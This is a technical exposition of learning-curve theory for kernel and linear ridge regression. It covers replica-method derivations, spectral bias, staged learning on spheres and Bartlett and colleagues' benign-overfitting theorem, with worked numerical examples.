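Z depends on the training set, so the calculation needs the average of log Z over training sets. Averaging Z itself would be easier, but a few rare training sets can dominate that average. Bordelon, Shan and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist* with a product of random factors, each 1 or 2 with equal probability. With 100 factors, a typical product is about 2⁵⁰, while the average product is 1.5¹⁰⁰, about 360 times larger. The logarithm of the product is typically close to its average.

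The replica trick replaces the logarithm with powers:

average of log Z = limit, as m → 0, of (1/m) · log(average of Z^m).

When m is a whole number, Z^m is the partition function of m copies of the regression, the replicas, all fitted to the same data. One can now average over the data before integrating over the coefficients. Let Δ_a = b_a − β be the coefficient error of replica a. On a training sample with features x and noise ε, that replica leaves a residual Δ_aᵀx − ε. If the features and the noise are Gaussian, the m residuals are jointly Gaussian, and the covariance between those of replicas a and b is Q_ab + σ², where

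Q_ab = Δ_aᵀΣΔ_b.

The average over the data depends on the coefficients only through this m × m table of overlaps, called the order parameters, however many coefficients there are. The diagonal entry Q_aa is the excess risk of replica a.

For large n, a single table Q dominates the remaining integral, and one finds it by setting derivatives to zero. To make this tractable, the calculation assumes replica symmetry: every diagonal entry equals some q, and every other entry equals some q₀. Each training sample then contributes a factor [A^m(1 + mB)]^(−1/2), with

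A = 1 + (q − q₀)/(nλT) and B = (q₀ + σ²)/(nλT + q − q₀).

In this formula, m can take non-integer values such as 0.3, so it can be taken to zero. T is then taken to zero as well. All replicas settle on the same ridge solution, so q and q₀ both become the excess risk. Their difference vanishes in proportion to T, and the ratio (q − q₀)/T tends to n(λ_* − λ). The effective ridge therefore measures how much the replicas' predictions differ at low temperature, or equivalently how loosely the data constrain them.

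Several of these steps were unproven in 2020. The derivation holds for whole-number m but then uses the result at m → 0. It also takes the limits in T, m and the size of the problem in whatever order is convenient. Replica symmetry is also a guess, though a mild one here, because ridge regression has a single minimum and nothing should split the replicas into separate groups. The Gaussian assumption is more doubtful, because it is exact for Gaussian features, and kernel features are generally not even independent. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a doctoral thesis, still calls the resulting formula heuristic, though mathematicians have since proved versions of it for particular classes of features.

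What Bordelon and colleagues could offer in 2020, besides simulations, was a second route to the same answer. It follows work by Peter Sollich on Gaussian processes, and it adds training samples one at a time. A matrix G records how uncertain each component of the target remains. Before any data arrive, its diagonal entries are the eigenvalues s_i. Let φ be the list of eigenfunction values at a new input. The new sample then lowers G by

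GφφᵀG / (nλ + φᵀGφ),

where the product nλ stays fixed as samples arrive. The average of this fraction is hard to compute, so Bordelon and colleagues average the numerator and the denominator separately, treat n as continuous and solve the differential equation that results. The shortcut does little harm when φᵀGφ is nearly the same for every input, as it tends to be when many components contribute to it. The remaining uncertainty of component i comes out as s_iλ_*/(s_i + λ_*), and the sum over all components is n(λ_* − λ), the same quantity as the spread between replicas.

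Canatar and colleagues claim too much when they present their formula as valid for any kernel and data distribution. The two derivations agree, but both describe the kernel by its eigenvalues alone, so they could share an error. Sollich and Halees, in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*, had already used an exactly solvable example to show that the accuracy of any prediction based on eigenvalues alone is limited in principle. *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2022) shows the replica formula failing for a Laplace kernel on low-dimensional data that thin out near a class boundary. In that case, the formula is right when the ridge is well above a threshold that shrinks with n, and wrong when the ridge is well below it.

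### Reading the formula

In the notation used so far, the formula is

excess risk = [Σ s_iλ_*²β_i²/(s_i + λ_*)² + (σ²/n) · df₂] / (1 − df₂/n),

where df₂ is again the sum of s_i²/(s_i + λ_*)², and λ_* solves

n(1 − λ/λ_*) = Σ s_i/(s_i + λ_*).

At λ = 0, this equals the bias plus the variance that Hastie and colleagues derived, except that the sums may run over infinitely many components.

As before, the average fit recovers the fraction s_i/(s_i + λ_*) of β_i, so λ_* marks the cutoff between the components the kernel learns and those it misses. Without a ridge, these fractions add up to n. This can be shown without the replica method, because the minimum-norm interpolator projects β onto the span of n samples. The diagonal entries of that projection are the fractions of each β_i that return as the i-th fitted coefficient, and they always add up to n. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) calls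 the recovered fraction the learnability of a component and builds its theory around this conservation law. If one eigenvalue rises, λ_* has to rise to keep the sum at n, so the learnability of that component increases and that of every other component falls. A ridge lowers the sum below n. No kernel can therefore do well on every target, and the choice of kernel determines which components are learned best.

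In the numerator, s_iβ_i² is the power of component i, its contribution to the mean square of the target. The formula multiplies it by the square of the fraction of the component that the average fit misses. The sum of these terms, B, is the squared error of the average predictor. The term with σ² is the noise that gets into the fit. df₂ roughly counts the directions in which the fit follows the data, because each well-recovered component adds almost 1 to it and each neglected one adds almost nothing.

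Adding σ² to both sides gives a tidier version:

excess risk + σ² = (B + σ²)/(1 − df₂/n).

The left-hand side is the total squared error on a new noisy response. B and σ² enter in the same way, so signal that the average predictor misses raises the error as much as an equal amount of label noise. The denominator magnifies both. If df₂ is half of n, the total error is twice the average predictor's.

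Canatar and colleagues call B the bias and everything else the variance. Hastie and colleagues hold the training features fixed when they define the bias, which gives B/(1 − df₂/n), so the two papers split the same total error differently. Under Canatar and colleagues' definition, the bias only falls as n grows, so any rise in the error comes from the variance.

### Spectral bias

Set the noise to zero. The excess risk is then a sum over components, in which component i contributes its power s_iβ_i² times

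E_i = (λ_*/(s_i + λ_*))² / (1 − df₂/n).

All components share λ_* and df₂, so E_i differs between components only because of the eigenvalue s_i. A larger s_i gives a smaller E_i at every sample size. Canatar and colleagues call this ordering spectral bias.

The relative gap in error between components also widens with more data. For two components with s_i > s_j, the ratio of normalised errors E_i/E_j is ((s_j + λ_*)/(s_i + λ_*))². It is close to 1 when data are scarce and λ_* is large, and it falls towards (s_j/s_i)² as λ_* shrinks. In that limit, a component with ten times the eigenvalue of another has a hundredth of its normalised error.

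The 2021 paper defines E_i as the average squared error in the i-th fitted coefficient, divided by β_i². Bordelon and colleagues warn that the error in component i depends on β_i alone only because of their approximation. The one-sample example shows how other components can contribute to that error. If the features are (2, 1) and the true coefficients are (1, 0), the response is 2 and the minimum-norm fit is (0.8, 0.4). The second fitted coefficient is wrong by 0.4 even though the true one is zero. It makes more sense to read E_i as the error that component i of the target causes across all the fitted coefficients. The total error is the same under either reading.

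Spectral bias also implies rates at which the error falls as n grows. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as i^(−c) and the powers s_iβ_i² as i^(−a), with a and c both above 1. Without a ridge, the fit recovers roughly the first n components, as *The Physics of Data and Tasks* also puts it, and λ_* is about as large as the n-th eigenvalue, n^(−c). The components beyond the n-th then contribute an error of about n^(−(a−1)). The remaining errors in the recovered components contain the factor λ_*², which is about n^(−2c). Bordelon and colleagues therefore find that the total error falls as n to the power −min(a − 1, 2c). If nλ is held fixed above zero, λ_* shrinks only as 1/n, the fit recovers about n^(1/c) components, and the exponent is smaller by a factor of c. For a = c = 2, a hundred times more data cuts the error a hundredfold without a ridge and tenfold with one. These rates assume noise-free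 labels, where a ridge helps little.

### Which targets suit a kernel

The ordering of the E_i leads directly to a way of comparing targets. Canatar and colleagues define the cumulative power distribution C(k) as the share of the target's power in its first k components:

C(k) = Σ_{i≤k} s_iβ_i² / Σ_i s_iβ_i².

If C rises quickly towards 1, the target lies mostly in the kernel's top eigenfunctions. Canatar and colleagues call this task-model alignment. They prove from their error formula that, for the same kernel and data distribution, a target with a higher C than another at every k has a lower normalised error (excess risk divided by the target's total power) at every sample size. If the labels are noisy, the result also requires the ratio of noise to target power to be the same for both targets.

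The proof takes a line. With three components, for instance, the normalised error is

E₃ − C(1)·(E₂ − E₁) − C(2)·(E₃ − E₂).

Spectral bias makes both differences positive, so raising C(1) or C(2) lowers the error.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 9, 1 and 1/9, and 100 components share each of them, which is enough for the formula to be trustworthy. There is no noise and no ridge. Target A has 80% of its power in the top group, 15% in the middle group and 5% in the bottom group. Target B has 20%, 30% and 50%. The cumulative power C at the group boundaries is 0.80, 0.95 and 1 for A, and 0.20, 0.50 and 1 for B. If the power is spread evenly within each group, A has the higher C at every component except the last, where both equal 1.

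| n | λ_* | Fraction recovered in the three groups | Normalised error, target A | Normalised error, target B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.6 | 0.42, 0.07, 0.01 | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 3.27 | 0.73, 0.23, 0.03 | 0.47 | 1.62 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.68 |
| 200 | 0.31 | 0.97, 0.77, 0.27 | 0.18 | 1.40 |
| 250 | 0.08 | 0.99, 0.93, 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.69 |

As a check on the row for n = 150, 0.90 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 1.5, which is n divided by the group size. The ratio df₂/n is (0.81 + 0.25 + 0.01)/1.5 = 0.713. For target A, B is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.086, and dividing by 1 − 0.713 gives 0.30.

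For target B, the kernel's predictions are worse than predicting zero, which gives a normalised error of 1, until n is well past 200. The error rises over the first 150 samples, even though every label is correct. Half of the target's power is in components that the kernel hardly recovers, and these corrupt the rest of the fit until the kernel learns them.

C does not show which of two targets is learned faster when their curves cross. For example, one target might have all its power in the middle group, while another has its power split equally between the top and bottom groups. At n = 50 the split target has the lower error, 1.0 against 1.3, but at n = 200 it has the higher error, 1.3 against 0.3.

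C alone also cannot rank two kernels, because changing the kernel changes λ_* and df₂ as well as the eigenfunctions. Canatar and colleagues sometimes use C more loosely than their theorem allows, for example to explain why telling handwritten zeros from ones takes fewer samples than telling eights from nines. The two tasks use different images, so the comparison is heuristic, as they acknowledge. It is plausible because the kernel's eigenvalues are nearly the same on both sets of images.

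### Equal eigenvalues

In one case the equation for λ_* has a closed solution. Let the kernel have N eigenvalues equal to 1/N and no others, let the target's total power be 1, and write α for n/N. With κ = nλ_*, the letter that Canatar and colleagues use,

κ = ½[(1 + nλ − α) + √((1 + nλ − α)² + 4nλα)]

excess risk = (κ² + σ²α) / ((κ + α)² − α).

Linear regression on isotropic features is a special case, with γ = 1/α. When the ridge is zero, κ is 1 − α for α < 1 and zero for α ≥ 1, and the excess risk reduces to the isotropic formulas of Hastie and colleagues for r² = 1.

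Hastie and colleagues mostly fix the data and vary the number of features, whereas Canatar and colleagues fix the kernel and increase n. The peak at α = 1 therefore means that more data can increase the excess risk. With σ² = 0.5 and no ridge, the excess risk is 1.0 at α = 0.5 and 4.6 at α = 0.9. It diverges at α = 1 and falls to 0.5 by α = 2. Physicists describe the sudden bend in κ at α = 1 as a phase transition. In their replica tutorial, Bordelon and colleagues credit Hertz, Krogh and Thorbergsson with noticing it first.

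A ridge removes the bend because it keeps κ positive for every α. With nλ = 0.5 and the same noise, the excess risk falls steadily, from 0.71 at α = 0.5 to 0.53 at α = 0.9, 0.50 at α = 1 and 0.28 at α = 2. The later discussion of when more data lower the error covers how large the ridge must be for a given amount of noise.

Few kernels have equal eigenvalues. The model deserves attention because a large family of kernels behaves like it one piece at a time.

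### Learning in stages on a sphere

When the inputs are distributed uniformly on a sphere in D dimensions and K(x, x′) depends only on the angle between x and x′, the eigenfunctions of K are the spherical harmonics. Gaussian and Laplace kernels meet this condition on a sphere, as does the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network, which describes how the network trains when its layers are infinitely wide. Harmonics of degree 1 are linear functions of the input, and harmonics of degree 2 are quadratic functions with the constant part removed. Because no direction on the sphere is special, all harmonics of degree k have the same eigenvalue s_k. Their number N_k is about D^k/k!. For D = 100, there are 100 harmonics of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and 171,600 of degree 3.

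The products N_ks_k add up to K(x, x), a fixed number such as 1. Each degree's share of that total is divided among all its harmonics, so the eigenvalue s_k is of order D^(−k) and falls by a factor of about D with each step up in degree. Bordelon and colleagues computed the spectrum of a ten-layer neural tangent kernel and confirmed that N_ks_k stays constant as D increases.

Now suppose that n is a moderate multiple of N_ℓ for some degree ℓ, so that λ_* is of the same order as s_ℓ. Lower degrees have eigenvalues far above λ_*. The fit recovers them almost completely, and there are so few of them that they use up a negligible part of the budget n. Higher degrees have eigenvalues far below λ_*, and the recovered fraction of each of their harmonics is close to s_k/λ_*. Each such fraction is tiny, but there are a great many of them. Write S for the sum of N_ks_k over all degrees above ℓ. The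 budget equation becomes

n(1 − λ/λ_*) = N_ℓs_ℓ/(s_ℓ + λ_*) + S/λ_*.

Moving the last term to the left turns it into

n(1 − (λ + S/n)/λ_*) = N_ℓs_ℓ/(s_ℓ + λ_*).

This is the equation for N_ℓ equal eigenvalues with a ridge of λ + S/n in place of λ, so the unlearned eigenvalues act as an additional ridge. The same effect appears in the kernel matrix, whose entries are the values K(x, x′) for pairs of training inputs. The contributions of high-degree harmonics nearly cancel when the two inputs differ, but they add S to every diagonal entry, and ridge regression also adds a constant to the diagonal. An interpolating fit with such a kernel is therefore regularised even though λ = 0.

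In the error formula, unlearned components act as extra noise. Their missed fraction is close to 1, so B includes nearly all their power in addition to σ². During stage ℓ, the effective noise is σ² plus the target's power in all degrees above ℓ.

Learning therefore happens in stages. The kernel learns the linear part of the target with about D samples, the quadratic part with about D², and the part of degree k with about D^k. Within a stage, the normalised error of the components being learned eventually falls as 1/α², where α is n divided by the number of harmonics. Bordelon and colleagues saw these stages with a very wide Gaussian kernel on normally distributed inputs in 20 dimensions, a setting with the same structure. When the ridge was small, the error dropped sharply near n = 20, the number of components of degree 1, and again near n = 210, the number of degree 2. A larger ridge made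 the drops less sharp.

Whether a stage also has a peak depends on how the effective noise compares with the effective ridge. Take a target with half its power in degree 1 and half in degree 2, correct labels and no explicit ridge. Dividing all eigenvalues by N₁s₁ turns the first stage into the equal-eigenvalue model, with an effective noise equal to the power being learned and an effective total ridge of S/(N₁s₁). In the limit of large D, the error measured against the full target, as a share of its power, is as follows:

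| n/D | S = N₁s₁ | S = 0.05 N₁s₁ | S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.44 | unbounded |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

When the spectrum falls slowly (S = N₁s₁), the error declines steadily towards 0.5, the power of the quadratic part, and stays there until n approaches D²/2. When the spectrum falls steeply (S = 0.05 N₁s₁), the error for the same target has a pronounced peak at n ≈ D. A Gaussian kernel much wider than the data has such a spectrum. Similar peaks can occur at later stages, which is how Canatar and colleagues get learning curves with several peaks.

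### Components that the kernel cannot express

The column with S = 0 belongs to the linear kernel K(x, x′) = xᵀx′, which has no eigenvalues beyond degree 1 and so cannot represent the quadratic half of the target at all. In the formula, a component with a zero eigenvalue has a recovered fraction of zero at every n. If P₀ is the target's total power in such components, the squared error on a new response is

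(B + P₀ + σ²)/(1 − df₂/n).

P₀ acts as label noise that more data cannot remove. The error against the target settles at P₀ when n is large, but it can peak first, as it can in any regression with noisy labels.

In the omitted-features model of Hastie and colleagues, the missing signal also acted as noise, but it was independent of the observed features. The product x₁x₂ on a sphere is uncorrelated with every linear function of x, yet x determines it completely, so treating it as noise is an approximation. This works when D is large, because the quadratic part then looks erratic from one training input to the next. It is less reliable in few dimensions, where neighbouring inputs lie close together and have similar quadratic parts.

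## When does fitting noise do no harm, according to Bartlett and colleagues?

On a sphere, the components that a kernel has not yet learned act together as an additional ridge. The same effect occurs in ordinary linear regression when the features include many directions of low variance. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) used this effect in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* to work out when an interpolator can fit noisy labels with almost no loss of accuracy. They call overfitting benign if the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator tends to zero as the sample size n grows, even though the interpolator reproduces every noisy label exactly.

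The assumptions of Hastie and colleagues rule this out. Bartlett and colleagues allow any sample size n and any spectrum whose eigenvalues have a finite sum, even if there are infinitely many of them. But they bound the error up to constant factors instead of giving its exact value.

### Two effective ranks and a split

Sort the eigenvalues and remove the first k. Two numbers, the effective ranks, describe what remains:

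r_k = (Σ_{i>k} s_i) / s_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} s_i)² / Σ_{i>k} s_i².

If m eigenvalues remain, both ranks equal m when those eigenvalues are equal and are smaller than m otherwise. r_k falls further because it divides the whole sum by the largest remaining eigenvalue, and in general r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k². For the spectrum 6, 3, 1, 1, 1, r₀ is 12/6 = 2 and R₀ is 144/48 = 3. Removing the two largest eigenvalues leaves fewer directions, yet r₂ rises to 3 because the three remaining eigenvalues are equal.

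The split index k* is the smallest k at which r_k reaches a fixed multiple of the sample size:

k* = min{k : r_k ≥ bn},

where b is a constant above 1. Call the first k* directions the head and the rest the tail. In the tail, no direction has more than a fraction 1/(bn) of the total variance.

Suppose there are 100 samples, five features of variance 1 and 10,000 features of variance 0.001. The weak features have a total variance of 10. Then r₀ = 15, and r_k falls to 11 at k = 4, far below n. At k = 5 only the weak features remain, and r₅ and R₅ are both 10,000, so k* = 5 for any b up to 100. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear and Nonlinear Settings*, Bartlett (2022) uses a two-level spectrum of this kind to explain the theorem.

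### What the theorem states

If k* is below a certain fixed fraction of n, noise contributes

σ² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the excess risk, up to a constant factor. The lower bound holds for the expected excess risk. The upper bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and it has an extra factor of log(1/δ) and a separate term for the signal. If k* is above that fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a fixed multiple of σ², and overfitting is not benign.

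Both terms are familiar from isotropic regression. The variance σ²γ/(1 − γ) is about σ²k/n when there are k features and far more samples than features, and σ²/(γ − 1) is about σ²n/p when there are p features and far fewer samples. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, interpret the theorem as a sum of these two problems, with the head behaving like classical least squares with few features and the tail like isotropic regression with very many.

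In the example, the two terms are 5/100 and 100/10,000, which add up to 0.06. The formula of Hastie and colleagues gives 0.053.

Since R_{k*} cannot exceed the number of tail directions, the second term is at least n/p. Benign overfitting therefore requires p to be much larger than n. But a large p is not enough. The tail directions must also have similar variances, or be so numerous that the differences in variance matter little.

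Like Hastie and colleagues, Bartlett and colleagues assume that the inputs x are linear mixtures of independent quantities. Each quantity z must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under some Gaussian distribution. More precisely, for some constant σ_x, the average of exp(tz) must be at most exp(σ_x²t²/2) for every t. The noise must also be sub-Gaussian, with a variance of at least σ² at every x. The upper bound uses the noise's sub-Gaussian constant where the lower bound has σ². The linear model must be correctly specified, so that the mean of y given x is exactly xᵀβ. Jointly Gaussian data with mean zero meet all these conditions if Σ has more than n nonzero eigenvalues.

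The constants depend only on σ_x, but Bartlett and colleagues do not compute them. Their theorem shows how the error added by fitting noise scales with n and the spectrum, but not whether that error is 2% or 20% of σ² for a particular dataset.

### How the tail becomes a ridge

The proof starts from the exact variance. Noise ε shifts the fitted coefficients by Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, which adds εᵀCε to the excess risk, where

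C = (XXᵀ)⁻¹XΣXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

The average over the noise is σ² · Tr(C). This equals the earlier expression (σ²/n) · Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ), but it uses the n × n matrix XXᵀ, which stays finite in size even when p is infinite.

Now separate the directions. Let z_i be the column of n values that the samples take along the i-th principal direction, divided by √s_i so that the variance is 1. Then

XXᵀ = Σ s_i z_i z_iᵀ

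Tr(C) = Σ s_i² · z_iᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²z_i,

and each direction contributes one term to the trace.

A_k is the part of XXᵀ that comes from directions beyond the k-th, and T is the sum of those directions' eigenvalues, s_i. Each diagonal entry of A_k is the squared length of one sample's tail part, which averages T. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two samples' tail parts, which averages zero and has variance Σ_{i>k} s_i². When many directions with small eigenvalues contribute, the diagonal entries are all close to T and the off-diagonal entries are small compared with T, so A_k is close to T times the identity matrix.

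It is not enough to check the entries one at a time, because n² small deviations can add up to a large one. Bartlett and colleagues instead look at vᵀA_kv for a unit vector v. This is a weighted sum of independent terms, and it is close to T except with a probability exponentially small in n. A set of 9ⁿ vectors comes close to every unit vector in n dimensions, and the exponentially small probabilities still add up to little over that many vectors. Every eigenvalue of A_k therefore differs from T by at most a constant times

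n·s_{k+1} + √(n · Σ_{i>k} s_i²).

The definition of k* comes from this expression. If r_k ≥ bn, then n·s_{k+1} is at most T/b and the square root is at most T/√b, so both are small compared with T when b is large enough. In the example, T is 10, and for Gaussian features the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that the eigenvalues of A₅ lie between about 8.1 and 12.1.

A ridge λ adds nλ to every diagonal entry of XXᵀ, and the tail adds about T, so the tail acts on the head like a ridge of T/n. This built-in ridge is the counterpart of S/n on the sphere. In the example it is 0.1, close to the effective ridge λ_* of 0.104.

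### Adding up the noise, direction by direction

For a head direction, the vector z_i appears twice in its term, once on the outside and once within XXᵀ. The two are dependent, which makes the term hard to estimate. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after one product such as z_iz_iᵀ has been added to it. It turns the i-th term into

s_i² · z_iᵀA₋ᵢ⁻²z_i / (1 + s_i · z_iᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹z_i)²,

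where A₋ᵢ is XXᵀ without direction i and is independent of z_i.

Dropping the 1 from the denominator increases the fraction, and s_i² then cancels. If A₋ᵢ were T times the identity, the numerator would be about n/T² and the denominator about n²/T², so the fraction would be about 1/n. The other head directions give A₋ᵢ some much larger eigenvalues, but there are at most k of these, so most of z_i lies outside the span of their eigenvectors and the estimate still holds up to a constant factor. Each head direction therefore contributes about 1/n, whatever its variance, and together they contribute about k/n.

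All eigenvalues of XXᵀ are at least about T, so each tail direction i contributes at most about n·s_i²/T². These bounds sum to n/R_k over the tail, which completes the upper bound.

For the lower bound, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that z_iᵀA₋ᵢ⁻²z_i divided by (z_iᵀA₋ᵢ⁻¹z_i)² is at least 1/‖z_i‖², which is again about 1/n. This holds for each direction with high probability, but there may be infinitely many directions, and then the small probabilities of failure add up to infinity. Bartlett and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that if each of many nonnegative quantities exceeds its own threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, their sum exceeds half the sum of the thresholds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, however many there are.

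The lower bound also applies when r_k is small. If r_k is below bn at some k, the trace is at least a constant times (k + 1)/n. A spectrum therefore cannot be benign if r_k stays below bn until k is a fixed fraction of n.

Splitting the directions at k* minimises the bound, up to the constant b. A direction adds about 1/n to the bound in the head and n·s_i²/T² in the tail, and these amounts are equal when s_i = T/n, the built-in ridge. By the definition of k*, the last head direction has a variance above T/(bn) and the first tail direction has at most T/(bn), which is the built-in ridge divided by b.

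### A tail can be too heavy

The tail shrinks the signal as well as absorbing the noise. Keep the 100 samples and the five strong features, and suppose that β lies entirely in those five with ‖β‖² = 1, so that always predicting zero has an excess risk of 1. Changing the variance of the 10,000 weak features gives the following values, calculated from the formulas of Hastie and colleagues:

| Variance of each weak feature | Built-in ridge T/n | Noise cost, as a multiple of σ² | Bias |
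|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.000001 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.83 |

In the last row, the penalty for fitting noise is 1%, but the interpolator also misses most of the signal. Isotropic features with p much larger than n are the extreme case. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) notes that the minimum-norm interpolator has high bias in that case, and that its success depends heavily on how the eigenvalues decay.

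Bartlett and colleagues therefore call a sequence of covariance matrices benign if three ratios tend to zero as n grows: r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*}. With the largest eigenvalue scaled to 1, r₀ is the sum of the eigenvalues, or the total variance of the features. Slowly decaying eigenvalues help to keep the last two ratios small, because the noise can then spread over many directions with similar variance. But slow decay also increases the total variance, which must be small compared with n for the first ratio to tend to zero.

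### A fixed infinite spectrum is rarely benign

Suppose first that the spectrum is infinite and does not change as n grows, as with a fixed kernel. Bartlett and colleagues consider

s_k = k^(−α) · (ln(k + 1))^(−q).

(They write β for the exponent q.) This spectrum is benign only if α = 1 and q > 1.

When α is above 1, the eigenvalues beyond the k-th add up to roughly k·s_k/(α − 1), so r_k grows in proportion to k. r_k reaches bn when k is about (α − 1)bn, which is proportional to n. More data therefore never makes the noise negligible, and the overfitting is at best tempered. When α is below 1, or α = 1 and q is at most 1, the eigenvalues sum to infinity.

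At α = 1 and q > 1, the sum is finite but r_k grows like k·ln k/(q − 1), slightly faster than k. As a result, k*/n and n/R_{k*} shrink, but only in proportion to 1/ln n. Going from a thousand samples to a million would roughly halve the error caused by the noise. This meets the definition of benign, though the improvement would be hard to notice in practice.

A result in the appendix explains why the range is so narrow. Removing the next eigenvalue multiplies the remaining variance by 1 − 1/r_k. In an infinite spectrum with a finite sum, the remaining variance must shrink to zero, which happens only if the sum of all the 1/r_k is infinite, so r_k cannot grow too fast. But if r_k increases steadily, it must grow faster than k for k*/n to vanish. Growth like k·ln k meets both requirements, while k·(ln k)² is too fast.

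The restriction is weaker if the spectrum can change with n. For eigenvalues k^(−(1+a)), with a small positive a that depends on n, the error from fitting noise is of order a and the total variance is about 1/a. The spectrum is benign if a tends to zero more slowly than 1/n. For example, if a = 1/√n, the error from fitting noise and r₀/n are of order 1/√n.

### Many finite spectra are benign

In a finite number of dimensions, the eigenvalues always have a finite sum, so they can decay slowly or not at all. For example, the infinite sequence of eigenvalues 1/√k has an infinite sum, but its first p terms are benign whenever p grows faster than n and more slowly than n².

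Bartlett and colleagues regard another case as more typical. Start with eigenvalues that decay exponentially and add a small variance ε in each of p directions, as slight independent measurement error in every feature would do:

s_k = e^(−k) + ε for k ≤ p.

Without the added variance, r_k is 1.58 at every k when there are infinitely many directions. It never comes near n, so the noise always does substantial harm. With n = 1,000, p = 100,000 and ε = 0.0001, the added variance totals 10. The noise term is then about 0.015 if b = 1 (k* = 4) and 0.017 if b = 10 (k* = 7), so the unknown constant b matters little here.

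The amount of added variance can also vary widely. Its total, εp, must be small compared with n, or it will shrink the signal too much, but it must not be exponentially small in n. The head grows as ln(n/(εp)), because it must include every exponential eigenvalue that rises above the built-in ridge. Even with a total of 10⁻²⁰, k* is only 52 for b = 1, and the noise term is about 0.06. For eigenvalues of the form e^(−k/τ) + ε, where τ sets the decay rate, the precise conditions are that p/n tends to infinity and that both εp/n and ln(n/(εp))/n tend to zero.

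Theorists often approximate neural networks, which have a very large but finite number of parameters, by infinite-dimensional models. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that the finite dimension may itself be important for overfitted networks to predict well. They present this as a conjecture, since their theorem does not cover neural networks, not even the very wide ones that behave like linear models.

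### A better bound for the signal

The weakest part of the 2019 theorem is its bound on the bias. When r₀ is below n and δ is not too small, the bound is a constant times

‖β‖² · s₁ · √(r₀/n).

The bound on the bias follows from the fact that the sample covariance Σ̂ is zero along the directions that Π keeps. The bias βᵀΠΣΠβ therefore equals βᵀΠ(Σ − Σ̂)Πβ, which is at most ‖β‖² times the largest error in Σ̂ along any direction. A known theorem bounds that error by a multiple of s₁√(r₀/n).

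The argument uses the length of β but not its direction. In the original example, with weak features of variance 0.001 and ‖β‖² = 1, the bound is 0.39 even without its constant factor. If β lies in the strong features, the bias is about 0.009. If it lies in the weak features, the whole signal has a power of only 0.001, and the bound is almost 400 times that.

However, a condition on r₀ is necessary for the worst choice of β. Bartlett and colleagues prove this for Gaussian features and noise of variance ‖β‖²s₁. If r₀ exceeds a constant times n·log(1 + r₀), then for any given length, some β of that length leads to an excess risk of at least a fixed fraction of ‖β‖²s₁, with probability at least 1/4. The proof uses a counting argument to show that n responses, recorded to limited precision, are not enough to distinguish all the coefficient vectors that must be told apart.

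Tsigler and Bartlett replaced the bound with one that depends on where the target lies. Let T again be the total variance of the tail beyond direction k. Up to constants, and with the ridge λ included,

bias ≤ Σ_{i>k} s_iβ_i² + (λ + T/n)² · Σ_{i≤k} β_i²/s_i

variance ≤ σ² · [k/n + n · Σ_{i>k} s_i² / (nλ + T)²].

The first sum is the power of the target in the tail, and the fit loses essentially all of it. The second sum is the bias of ridge regression in the head, with the built-in ridge T/n added to the explicit ridge λ. At λ = 0 the variance bound is unchanged. For positive λ, one also adds nλ to the tail sum in r_k before finding k*. Sometimes the built-in ridge is so strong that the best λ is negative.

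For a target in the strong features of the example, the new bias bound is 0.1² = 0.01, close to the actual value of 0.009. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 400 reduces this bound by a factor of 16, to 0.0006, but only halves √(r₀/n), to 0.19. For a target in the weak features, the new bound equals the target's full power, so the interpolator learns almost nothing.

*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) summarises the conditions in the same way. A relatively low-dimensional part of the feature space must contain most of the target, and the rest must have many directions of similar variance. These conditions apply to the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm. For the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, benign overfitting can depend on whether the features are Gaussian.

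Tsigler and Bartlett illustrate the mechanism by fitting 60 noisy observations of cos 3x with 2,000 cosine features. When all the features have equal weight, the fitted curve passes through every observation but stays close to zero elsewhere. When they divide the m-th cosine by m, the low frequencies recover cos 3x and the high frequencies absorb the noise. They call this second fit benign, but the theorem does not support that. The variances fall as 1/m², and even with b = 1 the split index is 61, more than the 60 samples. With such a spectrum, fitting the noise does lasting harm, even if the plotted curve looks good.

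### Without independent features

The cosine features are not independent, so the 2019 theorem would not apply to them in any case. Its proof uses independence mainly to show that the eigenvalues of A_k are all of similar size. Tsigler and Bartlett assume this directly. For their upper bounds, the features need only be sub-Gaussian, and the largest eigenvalue of A_k + nλI must, with high probability, be at most a constant multiple of the smallest.

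They also changed the proof. Instead of removing directions one at a time, they separate the whole head from the tail at the start. The fitted head coefficients b_head satisfy

b_head + X_headᵀM⁻¹X_head b_head = X_headᵀM⁻¹y,

where X_head contains the head features and M is A_k + nλI. Since the head has far fewer directions than there are samples, its sample covariance is close to its true covariance, and classical arguments then bound the error.

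A large effective rank does not guarantee the eigenvalue condition when features are dependent. Suppose we multiply each sample by √2 or 0, chosen independently with equal probability. The covariance stays the same, so r_k and R_k do too, and the features are still sub-Gaussian. But unless every multiplier is √2, at least one sample is all zeros, so XXᵀ has a zero eigenvalue and the model cannot fit a nonzero label for that sample.

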